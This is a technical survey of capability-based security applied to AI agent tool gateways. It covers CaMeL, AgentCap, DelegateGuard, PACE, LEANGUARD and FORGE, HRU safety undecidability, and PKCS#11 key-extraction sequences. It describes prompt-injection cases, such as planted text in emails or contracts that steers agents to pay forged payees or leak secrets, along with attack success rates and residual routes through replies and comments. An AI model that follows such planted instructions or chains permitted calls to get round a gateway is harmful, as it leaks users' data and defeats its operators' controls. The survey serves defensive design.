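A sandbox limits which services an agent can reach, but each service may still use its own access rights on any resource the agent names. To prevent this, Hardy preferred to have the caller supply a capability, which combines the name of a resource with the right to use it. That idea predates the compiler incident, and several AI agent designs from 2025 and 2026 build on it.

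### A list of objects and rights

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) proposed a way to control access on machines that ran many users' programs at once. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, would keep a list for each computation. Each entry, called a capability, pointed to one object and recorded what the computation could do with it. For a block of memory, this might be R (read as data), RW (read and write) or X (run as a program). The entry also recorded whether the computation owned the block and could therefore delete it or give others access.

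A program referred to an object by its position in the program's capability list. "Word 20 of object 3" meant word 20 of whatever the third entry pointed to. A program with five entries could not refer to any other object, even if its programmer knew that object's name, and it could not forge an entry because the supervisor kept the list. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of such machines, some earlier computers had similar addressing, but Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term "capability".

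Later designs extended the idea from blocks of memory to software objects of every kind. In the model that Miller and Shapiro describe, a program has a capability for an object only if it started with the capability, created the object, or received the capability in a message from a program that already had it. If two groups of programs have no connection between them, the programs therefore cannot create one themselves.

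An access control list (ACL) can record the same rights. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each object, each column is an object's ACL and each row is a program's list of capabilities. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that this does not make the two systems equivalent, as many people conclude, because the table shows only one moment and omits how programs name objects and how rights change. With ACLs, programs refer to objects through a separate scheme, such as file names, that conveys no rights. ACLs also have to name the programs, which is hard when programs start and stop constantly, so in practice they name user accounts. A capability list can belong to a single running program, or to an agent working on a single task.

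Rajani and colleagues formalized part of this difference. In their model, access control lets a program store and pass on a reference to something it may not change, and blocks only the attempt to change it. Their capability system prevents the program from getting the reference at all. They proved that access control permits everything their capability system permits, and more. Confused deputy attacks depend on this extra freedom, because it lets a caller pass a reference it can't use itself to a service that has the right to use it.

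### Hardy's compiler with capabilities

A Unix command can give a program either the name of a file or the file already open. In Miller and Shapiro's example, `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two names. `cp` opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file its user might name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`. Unix still runs `cat` with all the user's rights, although `cat` needs only the two open files for this job.

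Hardy's compiler works in the second style as follows:

1. The staff give the compiler a capability to write to STAT, the statistics file. Only the code that writes statistics uses it.
2. A user starts the compiler and passes it a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output.
3. The compiler writes the debugging output with the user's capability and the statistics with its own.

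Capabilities remove the confusion at step 2. In the original incident, the user only had to type the name of the billing file, BILL. Now the user cannot form the request without a capability to write to BILL. The set N of objects that callers can name is therefore a subset of the set U that they may change, so N ∩ (S \ U) is empty.

The compiler no longer has to check file names or keep a list of sensitive files. Someone with a legitimate capability for BILL can still pass it to the compiler, but that person could already overwrite BILL directly. STAT is safe from other users too.

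The compiler's programmer still has to keep track of what each capability is for. Miller and colleagues compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on a ring until a door opens. A compiler that tried its capabilities this way could become a confused deputy again.

### Narrowing, revoking and wrapping

In the basic model, a capability gives its holder full and permanent use of an object. To grant less, a programmer puts another object in front of it. For example, to give read-only access to a file, the programmer creates an object that passes on read requests and ignores write requests, and gives out a capability for that object instead.

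Revocation works in a similar way. Suppose a program called Alice gives another program, Bob, temporary access to a third, Carol. In a design that David Redell described in 1974, Alice creates a forwarder and a switch that controls it. Bob gets a capability for the forwarder, which passes Bob's messages to Carol. When Alice turns the switch off, the forwarder loses its pointer to Carol, so Bob's capability and any copies Bob has given to others stop working.

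A wrapper can also let only certain operations through. A calendar wrapper might let an agent check whether an hour is free but not read an event's title. A tool gateway is a wrapper of this kind, since the agent has the right to call the gateway and the gateway has the right to use the service behind it. The capability model makes such wrappers easy to build but does not determine which operations they should let through.

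These designs depend on how the objects behave. Miller and Shapiro note that the simple forwarder fails if Carol's answers include a direct reference to Carol, much as a credential broker fails if it returns a new access token to the agent. Forwarders also complicate audits. Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert wanted security officers to be able to list everyone with access to a compromised object. A list of only direct permissions would omit Bob, who has permission to use the forwarder but only indirect authority over Carol.

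### Capsicum

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. A program gives up its ambient authority by making the system call `cap_enter`, which Edge describes as a "one-way gate". The restriction also applies to anything the program starts afterwards. According to the manual page *Capsicum(4) lightweight OS capability and sandbox framework*, a program in this mode loses general access to the system-wide lists of file names and running programs, and can use only rights that it received explicitly. These rights include file descriptors, the small numbers a Unix program uses to refer to its open files, which work much like positions in Dennis and Van Horn's list.

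An image converter could open its input and output files, enter capability mode, and only then read the image. If a malicious image took control of the converter, it could damage the output but not open the user's email.

Programmers have to change a program to use Capsicum, though they can do so gradually. Watson and colleagues adapted several of FreeBSD's basic tools and the Chromium web browser. Capsicum limits which connections a program has, but not what a service does at the other end. If one of the program's open descriptors connects to a mail server, the program can still send any message the server accepts.

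### A macaroon, caveat by caveat

Capsicum's kernel keeps track of capabilities on one machine. Servers run by different companies have no shared kernel, so a right passed between them needs cryptographic protection. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token designed for this purpose. Anyone who holds the token can restrict it further without contacting its issuer, and each added restriction is called a caveat.

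A macaroon depends on HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a key and a text. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the right tag. The issuer has a secret key K and starts with an identifier. Each caveat then produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, caveat 1)

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, caveat 2)

The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest tag. The service checks it by recomputing the chain from K. Someone who receives the macaroon with t₂ can easily add a third caveat but cannot remove the second (Hacking Distributed, 2014), because that would require t₁, which cannot feasibly be computed from t₂.

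For the question about Thursday afternoon, a macaroon for a user named Maya could change like this:

| Who adds the caveat | Caveat | What the macaroon then permits |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar service | Account is Maya's | Every operation in Maya's account |
| Credential broker | Operation is "read" | Reading all of Maya's calendars |
| Host application | Work calendar, Thursday only | Reading Thursday in the work calendar |
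| Host application, just before sending | Expires in 30 seconds | The same, for 30 seconds |

The service checks every caveat separately and refuses the request if any of them fails. If P₀ is the set of requests the original token permits and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies caveat i, the final token permits

P₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

so another caveat can never add a right. An agent that adds "operation is delete" gains nothing, because no request is both a read and a deletion. The danger is at the other end of the chain. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an article from the hosting company Fly.io, warns that a token with no caveats restricts nothing and that services should not honour it.

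A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that a user has logged in or that nobody has revoked the token. Madden (2024) warns that developers easily overuse such caveats and make a system fragile.

Narrowing a macaroon does not change earlier copies. If the agent has the broker's broader version, it can use that instead, so the broker must give it only the narrowed one. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it unless a caveat ties it to one holder.

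### CaMeL and AgentCap

Capabilities alone do not stop a language model from following instructions in a stranger's email to use a valid right. Designs for agents therefore also restrict why an agent may use a right or where the values in its requests may come from.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, in which one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads emails and documents for the program but cannot call tools. The software that runs the program tags each value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks these tags before each call. The paper calls the tags capabilities, although they restrict data instead of giving a program the right to use an object. Planted text may change a value that the second model extracts, but it cannot add a step to the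 program.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead lets the agent plan freely and issues a new capability for each tool call. The agent states the tool, the arguments and one of a fixed set of purposes. If the policy permits the call, a policy engine outside the model signs a token for that agent, session, action and purpose, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must already hold a token for checking the balance.

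The stated purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it. The payee check is more important. The policy marks the user's request and certain data fields as trusted, and AgentCap refuses a payment if the payee's account appears only in untrusted text. An account that appears in both the request and an email passes this check.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a second benchmark, the share of successful attacks fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4, and the share of tasks completed fell by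 3.9 and 2.0 points, respectively.

Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from the tool definitions and the descriptions of the benchmark's own tasks. An operator may not have that advantage, because an operator has to write a policy for requests nobody has made yet. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy did not restrict or fields that it had not labelled. Others needed only a text reply from the agent, which no check on tool calls can stop.

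AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal, to make it harder to search for gaps in the policy. By default the score starts at 0.8, and one refusal reduces it to 0.56. The banking policy requires 0.8 for a payment. Each normal call raises the score by only 1% of its distance from 1, so an agent refused once at the start would need about 79 normal calls before it could make a payment. Three refusals in a row remove all its rights. These settings would quickly stop a hostile search, but also an honest agent that makes a few mistakes.

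### DelegateGuard and PACE

An agent that passes part of its work to another agent also has to pass on some rights. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give the example of a confidential contract that an agent has to summarize. It delegates the formatting to a helper, but the contract contains planted text that requests a copy for an outside address. Each grant in DelegateGuard records who holds it, for what purpose, which labels of data it covers, which operations and destinations it permits, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A helper's grant can only be narrower than its parent's:

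L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S, d′ < d

Here L is the set of labels, O the operations, S the destinations and d the number of delegations remaining. The marked letters describe the helper's grant. The helper's purpose must also be the same as the parent's or part of it. The formatting helper can send its work only to the user, so DelegateGuard does not send it to the outside address. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it stops working, even if a helper resumes later.

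Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, leaked data in 38 of 45 simulated workflows with planted instructions when run without DelegateGuard, and in 9 when run with it. It completed all 45 corresponding tasks without attacks. In a related test, a simple list of permitted destinations had the same leak rate as DelegateGuard. The capabilities helped with ten wrong calls to destinations on the list, all of which DelegateGuard blocked and the list allowed. In five of them the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five the helper was sending the wrong data.

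*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives an agent's rights from the user's authenticated request. Fixed software turns the request into capabilities limited by purpose, resources, arguments, amount of use and time. Text from a model cannot create or widen a capability. Before each tool call, PACE checks whether these rights cover the call's concrete effects. It also records where values came from and looks for a path from untrusted or secret material to a dangerous effect.

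Li and colleagues compared PACE with CaMeL and other defences. The table gives their AgentDojo results for the kind of attack that succeeded most often against each system.

| Model | Result | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Attacks that succeeded | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| | Tasks completed | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attacks that succeeded | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
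| | Tasks completed | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Attacks that succeeded | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| | Tasks completed | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

CaMeL reduced task completion by 15 to 28 percentage points. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, two of the models completed no tasks with CaMeL and the third completed under 4%. Part of the loss may be because a plan fixed in advance can't easily respond to what the agent later reads. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, who ran CaMeL themselves.

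PACE lost at most three points on the full benchmarks, but on a selected set of harder AgentDyn tasks, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues also tested the two checks separately on a selected set of AgentDojo tasks. Each check stopped every attack, but the check on sources cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the check on rights cut it only to 64.6%. Useful tasks often require an agent to read outside material before it acts, so a rule that blocks every action based on such material also blocks many useful tasks.

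The version of PACE in all these experiments lets the check on rights overrule the check on sources. This keeps agents useful, but the separation from untrusted sources that Li and colleagues proved for a stricter version does not always hold. They also let an automated attacker adapt to PACE in 30 cases. The attacker succeeded in none, compared with 21 without a defence. All 30 attacks aimed at effects that the user's request had not authorized, so the test provides little evidence about harm an agent could do within its rights.

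### Whether rights can be confined and taken back

Critics have long objected that capabilities spread without control and that nobody can revoke them. In W. E. Boebert's 1984 version of the argument, one program is cleared for secrets and another is not. Both can read the less secret of two memory areas. The uncleared program stores its capability to write to that area in the area itself. The cleared program reads the capability and can then use it to write secrets where the uncleared program can read them.

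Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if a program can store a capability wherever it can store data. Most capability systems keep capabilities and data separate. If the less secret area accepts only data, the cleared program can read data from it but never find a capability there. A program also needs a capability for another program to send anything to it, so an operator can confine a group of programs by giving them no connection to the outside. A forwarder like Redell's makes revocation possible.

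In a 2015 mailing-list message, Peter Gutmann objected that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" all sorts of myths, even if the solutions fail in practice. Miller and colleagues do point to working systems, including KeyKOS and EROS. KeyKOS confined programs in the 1980s, and researchers formally verified EROS's confinement method. Both systems are evidence that the methods work, but neither became widely used, so they are weaker evidence that ordinary organisations can adopt the methods.

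Miller and colleagues concede that both objections are correct if capabilities are like keys that anyone can copy and give away. This is a practical concern for agents because a token in a model's context is text, so an agent that can send text can send the token. AgentCap's gateway therefore checks which agent presents a token, and DelegateGuard checks that the caller is the grant's holder. A designer can also keep capabilities out of the context and give the model only each capability's position in a list, as Dennis and Van Horn did with programs.

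Even perfect revocation can't remove a document from the memory of an agent that has read it. Miller and Shapiro also claim confinement only for open communication, which leaves out the covert channels that Lampson described.

### Choosing the grant

Somebody still has to decide which capabilities an agent should have, and Tran-Truong and colleagues measured the effect of a single mistake in that decision. With the narrowest grants, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in a fixed set. When they added one outside address to the permitted destinations, as an operator might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. DelegateGuard had not changed and was correctly enforcing a bad grant. Some mistakes in the other direction, such as leaving out the right to send anything, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

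Sometimes the user's request determines what access to grant. A person who types the `cat` command chooses two files and grants access to them in one step, and an agent's host application could likewise treat attaching a file as granting access to it. But the request "pay this month's invoices" doesn't specify a payee, so someone has to decide whether an account number on an invoice counts as the user's choice. That decision determines whether a forged invoice gets paid.

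Capabilities make this decision easier to review because each grant is a written record that an operator can read before the agent starts. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend that the systems supplying the data label it, never the agent, and that a person or a company rule confirm each new outside destination.

### Two harmless rights that combine

The capability model allows an agent to read customer records with one capability and email them to a stranger with another, since the agent holds both rights legitimately.

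Suresh and Gao let a policy forbid such combinations within a session. Before deployment, a program lists which capabilities an agent could hold together under the policy. For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the program checked all 28 pairs, confirmed that the policy prohibited six, and found that none of the others joined sensitive data to an outside channel. It also found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a capability that another rule excluded.

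A rule about combinations of capabilities addresses a weakness of checking each call alone, but someone must label the capabilities correctly, and pairs of capabilities are not the only danger. An agent might copy records into a shared folder in one session and email the folder's contents in another. Suresh and Gao leave tracking across sessions to future work. The rule also has to count expired rights, because text the agent has read stays in its context after the token that let it read the text expires.

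### A proper grant to a service that is too general

The nine leaks that remained with DelegateGuard all came from code reviews. The helper needed permission to post review comments, which outsiders could read. Planted text could make the helper include details of an undisclosed security flaw in a comment. The helper, purpose, operation and destination were all correct, and only the contents of the comment were wrong.

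Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that no adjustment to the grants can fix this while the destination remains available. If a monitor ignores a message's content and length and permits a harmless comment, it must also permit a comment that contains a secret when the sender, purpose, labels, operation and destination are the same. Anyone who can read the destination can then read the secret. A monitor that examined contents stopped every leak in their tests, but it let only 20% of legitimate tasks finish because it could not distinguish a leak from a proper disclosure.

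Rajani and colleagues found a similar limit when studying confused-deputy attacks. In their simplest example, a privileged program copies a value from a place the attacker can change to a place the attacker cannot. The program chooses the destination and uses its own capability, so the attacker supplies only data. They proved that their capability system prevents all confused-deputy attacks if privileged code never holds a right the attacker lacks over anything worth protecting, apart from operations the designer has endorsed. Few useful programs meet that condition, and a tool gateway violates it by design because its purpose is to use rights the agent lacks.

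Rajani and colleagues' alternative is to track who has influenced each value and refuse to write an attacker's data to a protected place. AgentCap and PACE do something similar when they check the source of a payee's account. The full version of Rajani and colleagues' design also tracks influence through a program's decisions. It stops every attack in their model, but it can block harmless programs, and this kind of tracking isn't possible inside a language model.

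### Which routes capabilities close

Capabilities can almost completely close the route in which a service applies its own rights to an object the caller chose, provided the designer builds the gateway to do so. If a finance manager wants an assistant to pay only three suppliers, the gateway can offer three capabilities, each paying one fixed account. The agent then has no field for a fourth account, so text in a forged invoice can't supply one. The route stays partly open for other values, such as the amount, which need their own limits.

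Capability-based designs do not prevent attacks that combine permitted commands. A PKCS#11 handle with its attributes already resembles an entry in Dennis and Van Horn's capability list, since it points to one key and records what a program may do with that key. The caller in Clulow's example used two such handles exactly as their attributes allowed and still obtained a secret key. Lists of forbidden combinations can block the cases that a designer foresees.

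Capability-based designs also don't prevent disclosure through answers, because the right to ask a question includes the right to learn the answer. *Agent libOS* (2026) is a system for running agents that limits each operation by capabilities, task limits and budgets. For this reason, it also requires a separate check on where information may flow.

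## What can be proved about a gateway

Even if a designer chooses every grant carefully, some combination of grants may still give the agent the withheld power. Access control researchers have studied a version of this problem, which they call the safety question, since the 1970s. The question is whether a given subject can ever get a given right to a given object, starting from the rights that exist now. A subject is anything that acts, such as a user, a program or an agent.

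### A table of rights and the commands that change it

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a system as a table of rights, with a row for each subject and a column for each object, and a fixed list of commands that change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out simple operations, such as adding a right, deleting one, or creating a new subject. A command for sharing a file, for example, checks that the caller owns the file and then adds "read" to another user's entry for it. The model leaves out programs and data.

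In this model, a system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands adds that right to an entry that lacked it. Almost every useful system is unsafe in this sense, because owners can share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing from the table any subjects that the owner trusts not to pass the right on, then checking what the others can do. For a gateway, this would mean removing the administrator who writes the policy and keeping the agent.

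They also count a right that a command adds and then deletes before it finishes. Their example is an indirect read, in which one subject briefly gets another's right to read a file. This resembles a gateway that reads a file for an agent and returns the contents, so that the agent gets the data but no new right. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li prefer a definition they consider more intuitive, which counts only rights that remain after the command ends. That definition works for permanent grants, but it would miss most of what a gateway does for its callers.

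### Why no general method exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof shows that a table of rights can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The imitation works as follows:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
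2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which belongs to the subject whose cell the machine is reading.
4. Each of the machine's rules becomes one or two commands that check for these rights and replace them. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.

The system adds the right that represents the machine's final state only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore determine whether any given machine ever reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

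Using a separate algorithm for each system would not avoid the problem, because Harrison and colleagues also showed that for at least one system, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting table. Tripunitara and Li proved that the question remains undecidable when it names a particular subject, object and right, as a gateway designer's question would.

Real computers have limited memory, so they can't keep creating subjects forever, and the question can always be answered in principle, but answering it can take too long. A table with n yes-or-no entries has 2^n possible states, and Harrison and colleagues showed that even without commands that create anything, the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

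Some restricted models do have a general method for deciding safety. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Creating a file in their model of Unix takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes a more useful system, the take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. Rights in this model spread only along existing links between subjects and objects, and the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size. Ravi Sandhu's schematic protection model of 1988 gives each subject and object a type, and safety is decidable if no chain of creation leads from a type back to itself. Forbidding the deletion of rights does not alone make safety decidable, according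 to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University.

A designer may still be able to prove that a particular gateway is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can detect every ambiguous grammar, but people can write a grammar for a particular language and prove it unambiguous. Similarly, a gateway needs to be simple enough to analyse. A tool that runs any program the agent writes makes this impossible, because no algorithm can determine in general what a program will do.

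### Finding everything a caller can reach

To check a security API, researchers write each command as a rule that lists what the caller must have and what it gets in return. A program can then apply the rules until they produce nothing new. This gives C(K), the set of everything a caller that starts with K can obtain over any number of calls, and the program checks whether the forbidden result is in that set.

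A toy key store shows how this works. It contains a secret key s, which must never leave, and a transport key t. The agent has a handle for each but does not know either value. It does know the value of a key k that it made itself. The store has three rules:

- **Encrypt:** given the handle of t and a key's value, return that value encrypted under t.
- **Import:** given the handle of t and a key encrypted under t, store the key and return a handle for it.
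- **Export:** given the handles of two keys, return the first key encrypted under the second.

Each rule has a legitimate use, and none returns a secret in readable form. The agent can also decrypt anything encrypted under a key whose value it knows. The table omits results that don't contribute to the outcome.

| Round | New item | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Handles of s and t, and the value of k | Given |
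| 1 | k encrypted under t | Encrypt |
| 2 | A handle for k | Import |
| 3 | s encrypted under k | Export |
| 4 | The value of s | The agent's own decryption |

The store treated k as safe to export under because k had a handle, and the store had no record that the agent knew k's value.

Suppose the designer removes the Encrypt rule. The agent can still export s and t under each other or under themselves, but importing the results gives it only new handles for keys it could already use. It can also encrypt things under k, but no rule accepts the resulting ciphertexts. Further rounds therefore add nothing useful, and the value of s is not in the set. This argument covers sequences of any length, which testing cannot do.

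The toy store is easy to analyse partly because Encrypt accepts only keys. If it accepted any data, the agent could encrypt k, encrypt the result, and continue forever, so the set of reachable items would be infinite.

### Ten experiments with PKCS#11

PKCS#11, the standard interface to devices that hold keys, presents a further difficulty because callers can turn a key's permissions on and off. *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11* (Delaune, Kremer and Steel, 2008) includes these changes in its rules. For example, one key can be exported under a second key only if the second key currently has permission to wrap, that is, to encrypt other keys for export. In some earlier models, anything once true stayed true, so the analysis could produce attacks that combined two permissions a key never had at the same time.

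Delaune and colleagues proved that, for their rules, a search can ignore oddly formed items such as an encryption of an encryption. This limits the size of each item, but the problem remains undecidable if callers can create unlimited new keys. They fixed the number of keys and handles to make the set of possible items finite. They represented each item and permission as a true-or-false variable and used a model checker to search for a state in which the caller knew a protected key. The largest models had 128 variables, or about 3 × 10^38 possible combinations.

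They began with few restrictions and added another each time the search found an attack:

| Change to the configuration | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Only the restrictions in the standard | The caller wraps the secret key and then decrypts it |
| No key may both wrap and decrypt, even at different times | The caller imports a key it knows and exports the secret under it, as in the toy store |
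| No key may both encrypt and import | The caller exports a key under itself and imports a second copy for a different use |
| No key may both wrap and import | No attack, with up to four handles for each key |
| Public-key pairs added | The caller uses a public key to import a key it knows |
| The secret may leave only under a trusted key | The caller gets the trusted key first, and then the secret |
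| Trusted keys may also leave only under trusted keys | No attack |

The attacks in the second and third rows were new. Each repair was sensible and stopped the attack it targeted, but the next search often found another. A designer who repairs only reported attacks has little reason to think that none remain.

The two "no attack" results also cover only a few keys and the core commands for managing keys. Delaune and colleagues left out the commands that derive one key from another, for example, and assumed perfect encryption. When they added rules for a weak but common way of encrypting long keys, their search found two of Clulow's earlier attacks in configurations without trusted keys. They warn that security in their model does not guarantee security against flaws in the cryptography itself.

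### A proof for any number of keys

The configuration from Focardi and Luccio removes the limit on the number of keys. Applications run as normal users, who may call every command, while key managers create the wrapping keys and the security officer marks them as trusted. The configuration has five rules:

1. Every sensitive key must either be impossible to export or leave the device only under a trusted key.
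2. The security officer marks a key as trusted only if a key manager created it for that purpose.
3. Such a key may only wrap and unwrap other keys, for as long as it exists.
4. Nobody may export it.
5. The device must generate it, so nobody can bring it in from outside.

The fifth rule would stop the attack on the toy store. The agent could still import k, but k would never become trusted, so the store would refuse to export s under it. The device must also let only a key's owner change the key's permissions. The standard does not require this restriction, but Focardi and Luccio found it in Amazon's cloud service.

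The design was checked with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds counterexamples. Modelling every command in detail made the problem too difficult, so the model gives the attacker more power than a real attacker would have. The modelled attacker can freely use any key that encrypts or decrypts data, and gets any exportable key not protected by a trusted key. A proof against this stronger attacker also holds against a weaker one. Tamarin took about 90 seconds on a laptop to prove that sensitive keys stay secret for any number of users, keys and sessions.

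The proof assumes that the managers and the security officer follow the rules. Tamarin discards every sequence of events in which one of them breaks a rule, so the proof does not cover a manager who gives a trusted key permission to decrypt, even by accident. Harrison and colleagues made a similar choice when they removed trusted subjects from the table. The assumption is reasonable if few people have these accounts and no application can use them, but it has to hold in the actual organisation.

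The model covers encryption with shared secret keys and the main commands for managing those keys. Focardi and Luccio argue that the five rules protect the whole interface, but they proved this only for the part they modelled. The proof also covers only the secrecy of the keys, not how callers use them.

Checking such proofs by computer is useful because errors can survive for decades, even in some of the best-known work in the field. Tripunitara and Li found an error in the 1976 proof about commands with a single operation, which several textbooks had repeated. The proof assumed that deleting a right could never help to cause a leak. But under the paper's own definition, deleting a right and adding it back counts as a leak, so a deletion can be a necessary step. The theorem was still true, and they supplied a correct proof.

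### What LEANGUARD and FORGE prove

LEANGUARD and FORGE, the agent gateways that give reasons for their refusals, also come with formal guarantees, but these concern how the gateway applies its policy. Sankar and colleagues define when LEANGUARD allows a call:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurs)

The rules can refer to earlier events. For example, one rule lets an agent cancel a flight only after it has looked up the flight's details. Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of what the policy language means and proved that LEANGUARD's decisions match that definition for every policy and every history. The proof rules out mistakes such as treating missing data as approval. The computer checks the proof when an operator builds the policy, so the check doesn't slow down individual calls.

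FORGE expresses its policies in Datalog, a language of logical rules that comes from databases. Palumbo and colleagues have it record which messages and results may have influenced each action. One of their policies blocks an email if all of these are true:

Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

An action is tainted if it depends on untrusted material, directly or through any number of earlier steps. FORGE can always reach a decision on such a rule because the record contains finitely many facts. This is consistent with the 1976 result because FORGE determines only whether one proposed action breaks the policy now, while the safety question is about what any future sequence of actions could achieve.

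Both guarantees assume that every relevant action passes through the gateway and that the facts the gateway receives are accurate. FORGE, for example, does not cover a program that opens a network connection without using the software FORGE monitors. LEANGUARD's proof does not cover the step that turns a customer's words into a record of consent.

Even if these conditions hold, the policy may allow the effect that the designer wanted to prevent. Let T be the set of action sequences that can happen with the gateway in place, P the set that the policy allows, and H the set that gives the agent the withheld power. The designer needs two statements:

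T ⊆ P (the gateway enforces the policy)

P ∩ H = ∅ (the policy denies the effect)

Together, the two statements imply that no sequence in H can happen. Sankar and colleagues and Palumbo and colleagues prove the first under the conditions above and leave the second to the people who write and review the policy. The PKCS#11 studies mainly address the second. They assume that the device applies its rules correctly and examine whether the rules are good enough.

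FORGE's email rule allows an agent to read a secret file and, through its own mistake, send the contents to a stranger, because the email is not tainted. That is reasonable for a rule against prompt injection, but not for one meant to stop secrets from leaving for any reason. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a stricter policy, which lets an agent email only recipients with at least its own clearance. It would block this email to anyone with a lower clearance, but it would also block harmless messages to them.

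Sankar and colleagues' results show a similar gap in practice. In simulated customer service, agents carried out at least 33 calls forbidden by LEANGUARD's policy when they ran without it, and none when they ran with it. But a language model that judged the conversations against the businesses' full written policies still found violations in 6.5% of them when LEANGUARD explained its refusals, compared with 9.7% without LEANGUARD. LEANGUARD had allowed every call in the conversations that made up the 6.5%. An audit found that the judge was sometimes wrong, but also that the formal policy omitted some requirements and some consent records were incorrect.

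Neither gateway checks what the agent writes in its replies. In a separate test, attacks that worked through the reply alone succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases with LEANGUARD and 41.0% without it. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, the attacks that succeeded despite FORGE's policy on the origin of data also worked through the agent's final reply. They succeeded in only 0.2% of cases when the agent also received repeated reminders of the user's request. The agent completed fewer ordinary tasks with the policy (62.5%) than with the reminders alone (83.7%).

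A policy's author can also make mistakes when translating written rules into formal ones. Both teams used language models to help with this translation. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the written text. These checks can find a missing rule, but not a requirement that nobody wrote down.

### The argument from hardware modules to agent gateways

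The history of hardware security modules (HSMs) suggests that agent gateways will have similar flaws. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The caller is untrusted and may send any sequence of commands that the service accepts.
2. The service has many commands, and the results of one can be useful in another.
3. The service checks each command alone.
4. Therefore, some sequences have effects that the designer did not foresee.

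The conclusion does not strictly follow, because the toy store without its Encrypt rule still checks each command alone, yet the agent can't get the secret from it. Adding more harmless commands would not change that. But passing every individual check does not show whether sequences of commands are safe, so someone has to work out their combined effect before claiming that the service is safe. In the published studies, researchers who did this work for real devices often found flaws, which is separate evidence that harmful combinations are common.

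The first premise holds for agents. An injected instruction, a mistake or a learned aim can lead an agent to send requests the designer never expected. An agent is probably less methodical than an expert who studies a device's manual for months, but a guarantee should not depend on that.

The second also holds, and more strongly. LEANGUARD's tests on seven kinds of application involved 199 tools, while the IBM 4758 had about 150 commands. The number of tools also understates what an agent can do, because a single tool that runs shell commands can do the work of thousands of separate tools.

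The third premise is true of many gateways but not all. LEANGUARD, FORGE and AgentCap keep a history and can refuse a call because of what came before. This is an advance on the modules, but it catches only the combinations that the policy describes, which someone still has to think of or find by analysis.

### Differences that make agent gateways harder to analyse

Free-text arguments are the greatest obstacle to proof, because no rule can describe the contents of an email as exactly as it can describe the output of an HSM command. A designer can assume the worst case, that every email contains everything the agent has read. This assumption is safe, much like Focardi and Luccio's stronger attacker, but if the agent reads confidential material, every email it sends outside then counts as a leak.

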